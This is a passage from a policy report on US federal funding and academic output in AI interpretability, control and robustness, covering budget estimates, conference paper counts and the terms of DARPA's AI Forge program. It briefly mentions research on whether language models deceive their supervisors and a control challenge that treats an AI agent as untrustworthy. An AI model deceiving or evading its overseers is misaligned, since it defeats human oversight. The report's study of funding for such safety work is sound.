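A high estimate counts all of these lines in full. A low estimate counts only the relevant share of each line, on the assumption that the money is split evenly among the listed purposes or programs. It excludes NNSA's line because testing a model for dangerous uses doesn't quite fall under interpretability, control or robustness, and NIST's because its purpose is unstated.

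| Budget line, fiscal year 2025 (millions of dollars) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA programs that were ending | 18.4 | 53.8 |
| Homeland Security | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Department of Energy | 7.2 | 28.8 |
| NNSA | 0 | 30.0 |
| NIST | 0 | 43.5 |
| AI institutes | 6.6 | 72.3 |
| Total | 36.2 | 244.4 |

The low figure for DARPA is two fifths of $32.8 million plus a quarter of $21.0 million. The totals are 1.1 and 7.4 percent of the $3,316.1 million requested for AI research that year.

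This estimate mixes DARPA money from 2024 with requests for 2025, some of which Congress may not have granted. It also leaves out relevant work that agencies were already funding at a steady level, because most of the entries are changes from the year before. The biggest omission is probably NSF's ordinary grants to professors. NSF requested $493.6 million for core AI in 2025, and if a tenth of that went to the three subjects, it would add $49 million. The true figure could therefore lie outside the range, though it probably wouldn't reach half a billion dollars.

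DARPA's Explainable AI program offers a rough check. At the rates DARPA planned, the program's eleven development teams cost between $9 million and $22 million a year. That would have been 2 to 5 percent of the $412 million DARPA reported for AI research in 2021, the program's last year. The program was an unusually large effort on one of the three subjects, at an agency that took explainability seriously, so all three together plausibly account for a low single-digit percentage of AI research spending across the government.

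Universities receive less than the total, because some of it goes to companies, national laboratories and the agencies' own staff. None of these budget lines describes work on AI control in the narrow sense AI safety researchers use, though NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program or individual grants may fund some. AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026 to fund university research on interpretability, control and robustness, is too recent to be in these figures.

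### Money from outside the federal government

The supplements leave out spending by companies, foundations and other governments, including the private share of joint projects. NITRD notes that industry and other private partners contribute to some of the AI institutes. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on interpretability either, so both figures in a comparison of federal and company spending would be guesses.

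The size of the federal estimate still matters for judging what federal money adds to private funding. At $36 million a year, a single large foundation or AI company could match everything the government identifiably spends. Federal money would then add most by paying for things others neglect, such as training students or studying questions of no commercial use. At $244 million a year, the government would be a major funder, and its choice of topics would matter much more. The National Science and Technology Council describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments", which is the right aim. But an agency can't easily tell whether it is complementing private work on AI control if it doesn't know how much it spends on the subject.

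### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

The president's fiscal year 2026 budget request, sent to Congress on May 2, 2025, would have cut funding for AI research by 33 percent from the estimated 2025 level, to $2.8 billion. It would have cut funding for all federal computing research by the same percentage, so AI as a whole received no special protection. Funding for core AI would have fallen by 22 percent, and funding for the AI portion of other work by 46 percent.

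The National Science and Technology Council wrote a year later that this request "supports the priorities outlined in America's AI Action Plan", but the plan came out almost twelve weeks after the request. Officials had also credited a plan with a decision made before it in the earlier progress reports.

NSF is the agency that matters most to universities, and the request would have cut its AI research funding by 42 percent, from $890 million to $517 million. Funding for its other computing research would have fallen by 70 percent, so NSF favored AI in relative terms. If NSF had responded to the Action Plan by doubling the share of its AI money that goes to interpretability, interpretability researchers would have received only 16 percent more than before, because the AI total would have been 42 percent smaller.

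The budget requests would have cut DARPA's AI research by a quarter. The few increases they proposed in core AI included small ones at NNSA and NIST, which both test AI systems. The council warned that requests don't necessarily reflect what agencies spent after Congress passed its appropriations.

Appropriated money does not always reach laboratories. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that members of Congress questioned Kratsios in July 2026 about major cuts to NSF grants, including nearly $1 billion in grants that were being held up. That is more than NSF's AI research budget for 2025, although the delayed grants presumably cover all of science. Kratsios was not aware of the details and said that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. He also told them that overall federal research funding would fall in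 2027.

### Does AI for science compete with AI control?

At the same hearing, Kratsios pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in science. The pledge gives some indication of funding for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025, and which had no defined budget at first. The Department of Energy, which runs the mission, is connecting supercomputers, laboratories and datasets into one platform and has published 26 scientific challenges for researchers to tackle with AI.

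The pledge is larger than the federal AI research total for 2025, though Kovac does not say over what period agencies would spend it. The money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so it is not simply an addition to federal research funding. If those agencies have less to spend in 2027 and must set aside part of it for AI-enabled science, less will be left for everything else they fund, including most research on interpretability and control.

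NSF's *Unleashing a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery through the Genesis Mission*, a letter to researchers, invites proposals to the agency's existing programs, with "Genesis Mission:" at the front of the title, and announces no separate fund. It lists three interests: using and building AI for science, basic research that supports the mission's challenges, and training. It mentions the AI Action Plan, but not interpretability, control or robustness.

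The letter makes relabeling very easy. Research that supports one of the challenges can qualify even if it doesn't use AI, so a chemist working on a suitable material could join the Genesis Mission by changing a title. Similarly, interpretability researchers who study how a model predicts a protein's shape could present their work as a foundation for AI-accelerated discovery. A group that builds safeguards for a robotic laboratory could make a similar case, and its work would count as AI control in the broad federal sense.

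The Genesis Mission can support some of this research, mainly work that makes scientific AI tools more reliable. It is a poor fit for academic research on whether a language model would deceive its supervisors, and it mostly competes with that research.

Under regulations proposed by the Office of Management and Budget, political appointees rather than peer reviewers would choose which proposals receive federal money, according to Kovac. Thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios defended the change as a response to a decline in groundbreaking ideas and said that NSF awards would still be based on merit. If the rule takes effect, White House priorities will influence individual awards much more directly. The Genesis Mission would probably gain the most, given its place in the latest budget memo.

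## Did academic publications shift after the plans?

Research on AI safety, interpretability and explainable AI has grown enormously since the first federal plan came out in 2016. But the number of papers on explainable AI was already rising before DARPA funded any of them. Since 2019, safety research has also grown more slowly in the United States than in the other nine leading countries. Federal programs probably contributed to the growth, but nobody has measured how much.

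### Counts from the big AI conferences

The most recent count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It covers all 55,794 papers that three large machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 through 2026. It used a language model to sort the papers by subject, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3 percent, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3 percent, even though the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS.

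Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some on language processing and AI ethics. They found that safety research almost never deals with racial harm. To measure this, they had to count safety papers, whose share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. When they repeated the first round of sorting on a sample with a language model from another family, the two models' decisions to keep or drop a paper matched 98 percent of the time.

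The share of papers about safety is more informative than the total, because the conferences have grown several times over. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) also explains how AI tools now help researchers produce papers. Some of the extra safety papers of 2025 and 2026 may exist only because papers in general have become easier to write.

In both counts, safety's share rose from 1.5 percent in 2023 to about 4 percent in 2024. A federal plan released in May 2023 is unlikely to have caused the increase. Even researchers who applied to NSF's program on safe learning systems, which opened in February 2023, had only about a year to get from proposal to paper. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave researchers something new that they could study immediately.

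The AI Action Plan of July 2025 hasn't visibly changed the trend either. In the LessWrong figures, safety's share rose by 2.7 percentage points in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 2.2 in 2026. This is weak evidence about the plan's effect, since funding takes much longer than this to produce papers, but it does mean that the high 2026 share isn't evidence of early success.

The growth is also uneven across the three subjects that the Action Plan names. The LessWrong count includes 657 papers on interpretability, 298 on adversarial robustness and 9 on AI control. Silva and Oduro count 761, 127 and 2, respectively. Control researchers publish a lot outside these conferences, in workshops, preprints and blog posts, so the true number for control is higher. Still, with so few conference papers on the subject, even a small federal program could make a noticeable difference.

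Silva and Oduro searched more papers than the LessWrong project but found fewer than half as many on robustness, probably because they defined safety more narrowly. In both counts, explainable AI for ordinary systems is a separate class, so a paper that explains a medical classifier to a radiologist, the kind of work DARPA's Explainable AI program funded, would usually not count as safety.

### Georgetown's wider count

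Neither conference count includes the authors' countries. The best source for those is the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Observatory's *How we define AI safety* gives a much broader definition of safety research, which includes explainability, robustness, bias, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. CSET staff labeled a sample of papers by hand. The project then wrote rules that imitated their judgments, used the rules to train a classifier, and ran the classifier on all English-language AI papers in its database.

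The newest release, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024. It includes 11,829 safety papers with at least one US author, 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The release does not give safety's share of all AI research, but a rough estimate is possible from the Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, which lists nearly 200,000 papers on AI in medicine, about a tenth of AI research. That implies about two million AI papers in total, of which just under 3 percent would be on safety.

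The previous release, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, covered 2018 to 2023. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported an older Georgetown count that also put safety at 2 percent of AI research. In that count, safety made up 5 percent of the 172,621 AI papers that US authors published from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1 percent of Chinese papers. So safety already made up an unusually large share of US AI papers before the 2023 plan or the Action Plan.

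| Count | Papers searched | Safety papers | Share | Growth | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 55,794 at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% (8.3% in 2026) | share up about 25-fold | no figure |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% (6.4% in 2025) | share up about 13-fold | no figure |
| Emerging Technology Observatory, newest | English-language AI papers, 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 3% | US papers up 66% | 21% |
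| Emerging Technology Observatory, previous | English-language AI papers, 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% | papers up 312% | 30% |

The drop in the US share from 30 to 21 percent between the last two releases is at least partly an artifact. In the earlier release, 30 percent of 45,000 papers is 13,500 US papers for 2018 to 2023. The newer release has only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, although it replaced an early year with a later one in a growing field. The likely reason is a revision of the data on where authors work, which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes.

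### Explainable AI as the test case

Explainable AI is the fairest test of federal influence on publications because the 2016 plan listed explainability as a key challenge, DARPA spent four years and tens of millions of dollars on it, and enough time has passed for any resulting papers to appear.

Few papers on explainable AI appeared at major venues before 2016. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) includes 5 papers from 2014 and 3 from 2015. The number rose steadily from 2016 and jumped in 2018. Jacovi's *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) covers 5,199 papers, gathered by searching the search engine Semantic Scholar for at least two phrases from a fixed list, such as "feature attribution" or "model explanation", and then adding papers from curated lists and citations. Outside computer science, growth was fastest in 2016, 2018 and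 2021.

The 2016 rise came before DARPA's teams started work in 2017, and most of it came before the October 2016 plan. The 2018 jump fits DARPA's schedule much better, because the teams had been working for about a year by then.

DARPA's twelve teams could not have written most of these papers, though. Each team would have had to write more than 200 to account for half of Jacovi's collection. If DARPA caused much of the growth, it must have done so indirectly, by making the subject respectable or giving it a name that other researchers picked up.

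Counts also depend on the search terms. Jacovi could collect papers automatically only because researchers had recently converged on common keywords, which many older papers that explain AI systems never used. For *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* (2018), Castiello and Mencar used a broader search. In October 2017 they searched the Scopus database for words beginning with "interpretab", "comprehensib", "understandab" and similar stems, and found 5,735 documents, with publications taking off around 2000. About a third of the research came from fuzzy logic, a branch of AI that reasons with vague categories such as "fairly warm". Fuzzy logic researchers had worked on interpretability since the late 1990s.

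The search also returned irrelevant papers, including some on a scale for rating image quality. Even so, the results suggest that part of the apparent emergence of explainable AI in 2016 was an existing interest under a new name. The attempt to explain deep neural networks was new, and the conference series is a better guide to that work.

### Other reasons for the growth

The spread of deep learning could explain much of the shift. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that publication growth sped up after 2015 in all five AI subfields it examined, and named deep learning, large datasets and open data as likely reasons. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) also credits deep learning with part of the growth in safety papers since 2016. Deep learning brought more people into AI research and gave them systems whose decisions nobody could follow. The second effect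 can explain why explainable AI's share of publications rose along with its total.

European law is another possible cause of the growth. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018, so its dates match the growth spurts about as well as DARPA's do. Many researchers read the regulation as giving people a "right to explanation" when a computer makes a decision about them. A paper on that right is the third most cited of Jacovi's mathematical works on explainable AI. Castiello and Mencar gave both the regulation and DARPA's program as reasons to study the subject, and many researchers probably saw it the same way at the time.

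Free software made the field easy to join. LIME, a 2016 tool, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complicated model's behavior near that case. SHAP, from 2017, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Computer scientists in Jacovi's collection cite the papers that introduced these two tools more than any others. A doctor with a dataset could run either tool without inventing a new method, which would help explain why explainable AI spread so quickly into medicine. LIME came out before DARPA's teams started work, so the program cannot have produced it.

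Companies also published a great deal. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) estimates how many papers large technology firms would have published at AI conferences without that win and compares the estimate with how many they did publish. The average gap was close to zero before 2012 and reached around 180 papers in 2019.

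*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It found 438 from a group of academic institutions, or 14 percent of their generative AI papers, and 255 from companies, or 20 percent of theirs. Company researchers also work with academics. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers in the LessWrong count, and someone else led many of them.

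The recent growth of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a network, is hard to credit to grants of any kind. *A genealogy of AI safety*, one person's dataset of events, grants and preprints, lists about 34 papers on the subject in 2020 and 657 in 2025, but only about $1 million in grants for it. The dataset surely misses some grants, and general support for a laboratory can pay for interpretability work without mentioning it. But researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the papers that started this line of work, and their salaries aren't recorded as grants.

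Deep learning and open tools together explain the start of the growth in 2016 better than federal funding does. DARPA may have contributed from 2018 on, but so many causes arrived within two years of each other that the dates alone can't separate their effects.

### Growth in the US and elsewhere

If US plans and programs were the main cause of the growth, researchers in the US should have increased their output faster than researchers elsewhere. The opposite happened. These are the Emerging Technology Observatory's figures for safety papers from 2019 to 2024:

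| Country | Safety papers | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% |

Part of the difference in growth arises because the US started with far more papers, so the same number of added papers is a smaller percentage increase. US output has also grown slowly in other parts of AI. In research on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, the number of US papers grew by 28 percent over the same period, while the number of Chinese papers grew by 268 percent.

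Those figures allow a slightly better comparison, between the growth of safety and autonomy papers within each country. In the US, safety papers grew to 1.66 times their 2019 level and autonomy papers to 1.28 times, so the safety multiple was about 30 percent higher. In China, the multiples were 4.65 and 3.68, so the safety multiple was about 26 percent higher. The difference between the countries is too small to be meaningful, given how rough the classifier is. These figures show no sign of a push toward safety specific to the US.

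The table is also evidence against European law as the main driver, at least after 2019. Publications from Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom did not grow noticeably faster than those from Canada, Australia and Japan. But the regulation had already taken effect by then, and companies outside Europe must also follow it if they serve European customers.

None of this rules out a federal effect. Ideas and software cross borders, so DARPA's program may have led to papers in Munich or Beijing, and a comparison between countries would then not show its influence. Other governments have also funded this research. The figures cover AI safety broadly and start in 2019. Answering this question requires a comparable series by country for explainable AI that starts before 2016, and nobody seems to have published one.

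### What funding acknowledgments can show

Most journals and many conferences let authors thank their funders in a note at the end of the paper. These acknowledgments are the most direct link between a grant and a publication, and databases collect them.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 51 percent acknowledged a public or nonprofit funder and 10 percent acknowledged a company. The company-funded share rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. The 51 percent figure includes funders worldwide, and the largest government funder of AI research is Chinese, so the figure does not measure US federal influence.

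*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) is the closest thing to a study linking AI papers to federal grants. They grouped 104.9 million papers from all of science into clusters based on citations, identified 600 large clusters on AI, and used acknowledgments to see which ones NSF, the National Institutes of Health and four foreign funders supported. NSF was among the funders most likely to support clusters forecast to grow extremely fast. This could mean that NSF money makes topics grow, but it could equally mean that NSF's reviewers notice popular topics, or that researchers who are good at picking topics are also good at winning grants.

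A count of funding acknowledgments is best read as a minimum, because most papers lack funding data. Of those 104.9 million papers, 86.9 million named no funder, so Rahkovsky and colleagues concluded that direct comparisons of funders were impossible. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters* found funding data for only about a third of papers in 15 fast-growing areas where AI meets biology, though NIH and NSF still appeared on thousands of them.

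Even complete acknowledgments couldn't show whether the research would have happened without the grant, and they can mislead about which grant paid for what. A professor may acknowledge a robotics grant in an interpretability paper because the same student worked on both projects. A grant can also influence papers that never mention it, for example when a student whose training was funded by DARPA moves to another laboratory.

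The LessWrong project searched its safety papers for funders, but only for philanthropies and organizations within the AI safety community. Open Philanthropy appeared in 120 papers, twelve times as many as the next funder. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organization or funder on the project's list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth came from outside that community, and federal grants could have paid for some of it. Searching the other 804 papers for NSF and DARPA award numbers would be an easy way to find out how much.

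### When the official words change

The government's vocabulary for this research keeps changing. In the early 2020s NSF put "trustworthy" in the names of its institutes, while the Action Plan uses "control" instead. In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A researcher who studies how to verify the behavior of a learning system could have described the same project as trustworthy AI in 2021, safe AI in 2023 and controllable AI in 2026. A keyword search would count each change of label as a decline in one topic and a boom in another.

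In the most extreme case, an executive order on September 29, 2026 told agencies to use the term "super intelligence". NSF's page on artificial intelligence, now titled *Super Intelligence*, states that the agency "has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s". The page's link for finding grants still searches for "artificial intelligence". If grant applicants copy the new term, its count in award abstracts will rise sharply in 2027, but most of those grants will not be about superintelligence as AI safety researchers use the word, to mean a system far more capable than people.

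Some words are too common to measure a field's growth, even when officials don't interfere with their use. *A genealogy of AI safety* dropped "interpretability" from its search because the word brought in almost all of machine learning. "Control" is an even worse search term. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) looked for keywords that surged in both NSF awards and published papers, and "control" was one of eight, years before anyone had proposed AI control as a field. "Machine learning" surged in awards and papers at the same time, in 2017 and 2018, so the keywords don't show whether NSF led researchers or followed them.

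Using a language model to classify papers by their whole abstracts avoids the crudest mistakes, such as confusing a thermostat with a safeguard on an AI agent. But abstracts are the researchers' own descriptions of their work, and a researcher who wants to relabel a project will start there. The choice of definition also affects the findings, as a 2023 CSET report concluded after comparing several ways of finding AI papers in the same database.

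An engineer who relabels a project will probably go on citing the same papers and so stay in the same cluster of related papers. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used such clusters from CSET's map of science to study robustness and interpretability, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring trustworthy AI research* did the same with 18 clusters. New clusters take years to form, so this method is slow to detect a shift.

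### A comparison that would identify an effect

A national plan reaches every US university on the same day, so comparing papers from before and after it can't separate the plan's effect from the effect of ChatGPT or anything else that happened around then. Researchers need to compare a group that the plan should affect strongly with a similar group that it should affect weakly.

Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, found such groups for a different policy. In early 2025, news organizations published a list of words, including "diversity" and "climate crisis", that federal agencies were using to flag research. Rohner and colleagues collected 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. They compared papers from US universities that depend heavily on federal research money with papers from less dependent ones, and then with papers from the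 United Kingdom. The two US groups had followed similar trends before 2025. Afterward, the chance that a paper used a flagged word while discussing gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the dependent universities.

About half of that decline came from papers whose main research question concerned one of those topics, so the change went beyond wording. The decline also occurred among papers that acknowledged no federal funding. It appeared only when a language model checked how each paper used the flagged words. A plain count of those words showed no such drop, so keyword counts can miss a real change as well as suggest a false one. The estimate also depends on how authors are classified. When Rohner and colleagues classified them only by their own university, instead of by the whole team's, it fell to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

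The same design would work for explainable AI. The treated group would be computer scientists at US universities that relied heavily on DARPA and NSF before 2016. The untreated group would be those at US universities that relied on other money, with Canadian universities as a second comparison group. European universities would be a poor comparison because the data protection law pushed them toward the same subject and at least one of them, the University of Amsterdam, was on a DARPA team. The outcome would be the share of each group's papers from about 2010 to 2022 that explain AI systems, with each paper classified by its methods and citations.

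In a hypothetical example, if the share rose from 1 to 5 percent in the treated group and from 1 to 4 percent in the untreated group, the estimated federal effect would be one percentage point. The other three points of the treated group's increase would be attributed to deep learning, open tools and other factors that affected both groups. The estimate would be credible only if the two groups' shares had followed parallel trends before 2016.

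This would measure the combined effect of the plan and DARPA's program. To isolate the program's effect, researchers could compare the winning teams with bidders who narrowly lost, if DARPA released its scores. The 2016 plan's effect would be harder to isolate, since the plan named so many topics that few were left for comparison. The effect of recent memos would be easier to isolate, because the September 2025 budget memo named interpretability and the July 2026 memo dropped it. If the memos influence research, interpretability work should first speed up and then slow down at the universities that depend most on federal money. Researchers would have to account for the cuts to NSF, which would hit those same universities at the same time.

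Nobody appears to have run this comparison for any federal AI plan. Rohner and colleagues' result makes an effect more plausible because it suggests that academics respond to signals from the federal government even in work it doesn't fund. But those economists were reacting to a threat, and an economist can drop a sensitive topic quickly. Taking up interpretability requires months of learning, and a priority document alone provides no money for this.

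## What has the 2025 AI Action Plan produced at universities?

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 has led to one federal program devoted to interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. By late August 2026 the program, AI Forge, had 129 participating institutions and had closed its first call for proposals. Three months later there was no public sign of an award. The plan has given universities a program to apply to, but it is too early to look for papers from it.

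### What the White House recommended

The three subjects have their own heading in the plan, and the argument under it is mostly military. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. That makes AI systems hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in "defense, national security, or other applications where lives are at stake". The wording comes from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan in a Georgetown archive of AI policy documents. Under this heading the White House made three recommendations:

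- DARPA should lead a technology development program on the three subjects, in collaboration with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- The forthcoming National AI R&D Strategic Plan should give the three subjects priority.
- Five federal bodies and their academic partners should coordinate a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws.

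The first recommendation is unusually specific for a priority document because it names a lead agency. MITRE had complained in 2018 that the White House's research plan didn't do this for each goal. DARPA has since set up the recommended program. The hackathon involves five federal bodies but has no lead agency.

Outside experts liked the idea of the program but wanted to see the details. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the AI policy think tank IAPS, hoped the government would add topics that industry neglects, such as what happens when several AI agents interact. DARPA later included that topic in AI Forge.

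AI Forge is a much better example of a plan leading to a program than anything from 2016 to 2023. DARPA had formulated its Explainable AI program before the first plan existed, whereas AI Forge became public ten months after the Action Plan. The program's founding report, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), quotes the plan's recommendation and cites its page number. Even stronger evidence is that AI Forge has the lead agency, the two partners and the three subjects that the White House listed.

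DARPA may still have suggested the program to the White House. When a recommendation names an agency and its partners, they could easily have agreed to it beforehand. In that case, the plan mostly announced a decision that had already been made.

### Is there a new strategic plan?

The National AI R&D Strategic Plan succeeds the plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023. The administration was already working on it in June 2025, when CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, urged officials to include high-risk projects on robustness, reliability and interpretability. A month later, the Action Plan directed OSTP to publish it.

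It is unclear whether OSTP had published a new strategic plan for AI research by December 2026. The limited evidence suggests that it hadn't by the end of that summer. In June 2026, DARPA cited the Action Plan as its authority for AI Forge's three subjects, although a new federal plan for AI research would have been the natural thing to cite. The Wilson Center's detailed review, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), doesn't mention a new strategic plan either. But it also doesn't mention AI Forge, which existed by then, so the omission is weak evidence.

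If the strategic plan is still unpublished, it has missed its legal deadline of May 2026. DARPA evidently didn't need to wait for it. When the plan does come out, interpretability and control will compete with other research in it. The White House also wanted the plan to prioritize new paradigms that "advance the capabilities of AI", a goal that appeals to many more computer scientists.

### From a workshop to a first call

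DARPA and its partners began with a workshop in January 2026. Eight leading AI companies attended, as did chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. They and other officials agreed on a list of research problems. DARPA's account of the workshop mentions no universities, although universities are supposed to do the research.

The list came out on June 1, 2026, with fifteen challenges, five each on interpretability, control and robustness. The interpretability challenges cover explaining what AI systems do and why they fail, including systems that act over many steps. The control challenges cover keeping AI systems within bounds, correcting them while they run and collecting evidence that they will behave. The robustness challenges cover defenses against deliberate attack and ways to measure how well they work.

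DARPA defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which would include a great deal of ordinary engineering. However, one of AI Forge's control challenges starts from the assumption that the AI agent itself may not be trustworthy. None of the agencies' budget lines for fiscal year 2025 described control in this narrow sense, so this request is new, even if the rest of the heading is broad.

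DARPA justifies the program with a version of the additionality argument, that these problems are underfunded because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is convincing for some of them, such as meeting the military's certification standards, but less so for interpretability, which AI companies already study and publish on. DARPA also hopes to make these research directions less risky to invest in, so that the companies will fund them. Where that works, the companies might have done the research later anyway, in which case the federal money will have made it happen sooner.

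The program's goals are also narrower than those of many people who study AI safety. According to NSF, AI Forge is based on the hypothesis that research on the three subjects can speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. A method that makes officers comfortable deploying an AI agent would be a success by that standard. A safety researcher would find it at least as valuable to learn that nobody can yet control such agents reliably, but that result would be awkward to demonstrate to the program's sponsors.

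Along with the report, DARPA issued a request for information, which gave universities three weeks to describe what they could do. Nearly 130 replied. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that runs the program's forum of universities, companies and agencies, then sent out the first call for proposals. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that operates the forum's website, sets out the rest of the procedure:

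1. A university sends Riverside Research an abstract of at most five pages, plus résumés and forms.
2. The AI Forge Governing Council chooses some of the abstracts, and those teams present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
3. The council picks the winners.
4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
5. The team works for twelve months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

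The first call had closed by August 27, 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. That was less than ten weeks after the deadline for the request for information and thirteen months after the Action Plan. This was much faster than the budget route because DARPA could start right away.

### What nearly 130 replies are worth

DARPA concludes on its *AI Forge* program page that the response "validates the urgent, nationwide demand" for the program, but the replies are much weaker evidence of demand than that suggests.

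DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) is a request for information, not a solicitation, so universities win no money by answering it. DARPA asked each university for a single response of up to eight pages, approved by a vice president for research or someone of similar rank. It asked about facilities, partnerships with defense companies, past achievements in the three subjects, and whether the university had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days. The responses would go toward a repository of interested universities. Spending a week or two to get on that list is an easy decision for a research office, whether or not any professor plans to change topics.

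In the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026), the research office invited faculty to contribute to the university's reply by submitting up to 250 words on their achievements and another 250 on their facilities. It suggested funded projects, major publications and industry collaborations as examples, but did not ask for research ideas. A professor who had published on fooling image classifiers in 2019 and then moved to other topics could have strengthened the reply by filling in the form truthfully.

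So the replies mostly describe work that universities had already done, perhaps with the relevant parts put first. This helps DARPA decide whom to invite, but it shows only that universities are interested, not that they have redirected their research.

DARPA asked every university to rank interpretability, control and robustness by interest and to explain the ranking. The replies would help, but DARPA promised not to release the submissions to the public. If most universities put robustness first, for instance, that would suggest that few people are ready to work on control, as the tiny number of conference papers on control also suggests.

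The forum's website lists 129 institutions. They include MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, but also Dakota State University, the University of Central Arkansas and a medical research institute in Kansas. Stanford, Princeton and the University of Washington, which all have strong AI departments, were not listed in late August, though their researchers can still take part through another university's project. The list therefore seems to reflect how research offices felt about the program at least as much as where the expertise is.

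### Who can apply on these terms

The rules of the first call, which GovSignals summarizes in a Q&A, strongly affect whether AI Forge can bring new people into these subjects.

Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge, so at a university with five capable groups, four can't lead a proposal. Researchers may submit an abstract directly with a letter of endorsement from the administration, but if two arrive from the same university, only the first that meets the requirements is reviewed. A sensible administration will therefore hold its own competition first, and the safest choice is the group with the longest record. The rule favors a professor who is the only one interested at a small university, because that professor has no internal rivals. It spreads the chances more evenly over the country and probably deprives the program of some good proposals from its strongest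 departments. Those groups can still join other universities' teams, which doesn't count against the limit.

The first cycle capped funding at $1.5 million per project, including overhead, the share a university keeps for buildings and administration. In June, DARPA had mentioned $750,000 to "$3M or higher". If a university charges overhead at 50 percent of direct costs, $1.5 million leaves $1 million for the research itself. That is a lot for a single year, and it can pay for part of a professor's salary, a release from teaching, several postdoctoral researchers and a group of students. Applicants also estimate how much cloud computing or model access they need, with no fixed ceiling, and the program supplies it separately. A group without its own cluster can therefore compete on more equal terms than it could for an ordinary grant.

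Time is the harder constraint, because projects last twelve months and end with a demonstration. DARPA's Explainable AI teams had four years. A professor from another field who needs half a year to learn the subject would have half a year left to produce something. A professor who hires students for an AI Forge project also has to find other funding for their remaining years. People who already have working code, trained students and a half-finished idea can use the year much better.

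The principal investigator must spend at least 20 percent of their time, or about one day a week, on the project for the full year. This makes it difficult for a famous professor to put their name on the proposal and leave the work to others. It also excludes people who have already committed their time to other grants. Co-leads have no minimum, though reviewers consider whether their stated commitment is enough.

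Only US citizens and permanent residents may serve as principal investigator or co-lead, but foreign researchers can do almost everything else. For example, a researcher on an H-1B visa, as many foreign professors are in their first years at a US university, may be the technical lead if an eligible colleague is the principal investigator. The final rule is looser than the one DARPA expected in June, which would have applied the limit to all key research personnel. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must file a justification and identity documents and be approved before the pitch stage. For a laboratory where most students come from abroad, this is a lot of paperwork for a five-page submission that may not advance.

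The program also expects winners to release their work under a permissive open-source license. Open release could matter more than any single project, because researchers who never apply could use the results, as they can with GARD's public tools.

Together, the terms suit researchers who already work on interpretability, control, robustness or a related topic. The program can most easily produce new projects by established groups. A computer vision professor who wants to move into AI control would do better to join such a group's team first, which the rules allow. Losing applicants may also revise their ideas for later cycles, which come roughly every six months.

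### No award in public, and a second cycle

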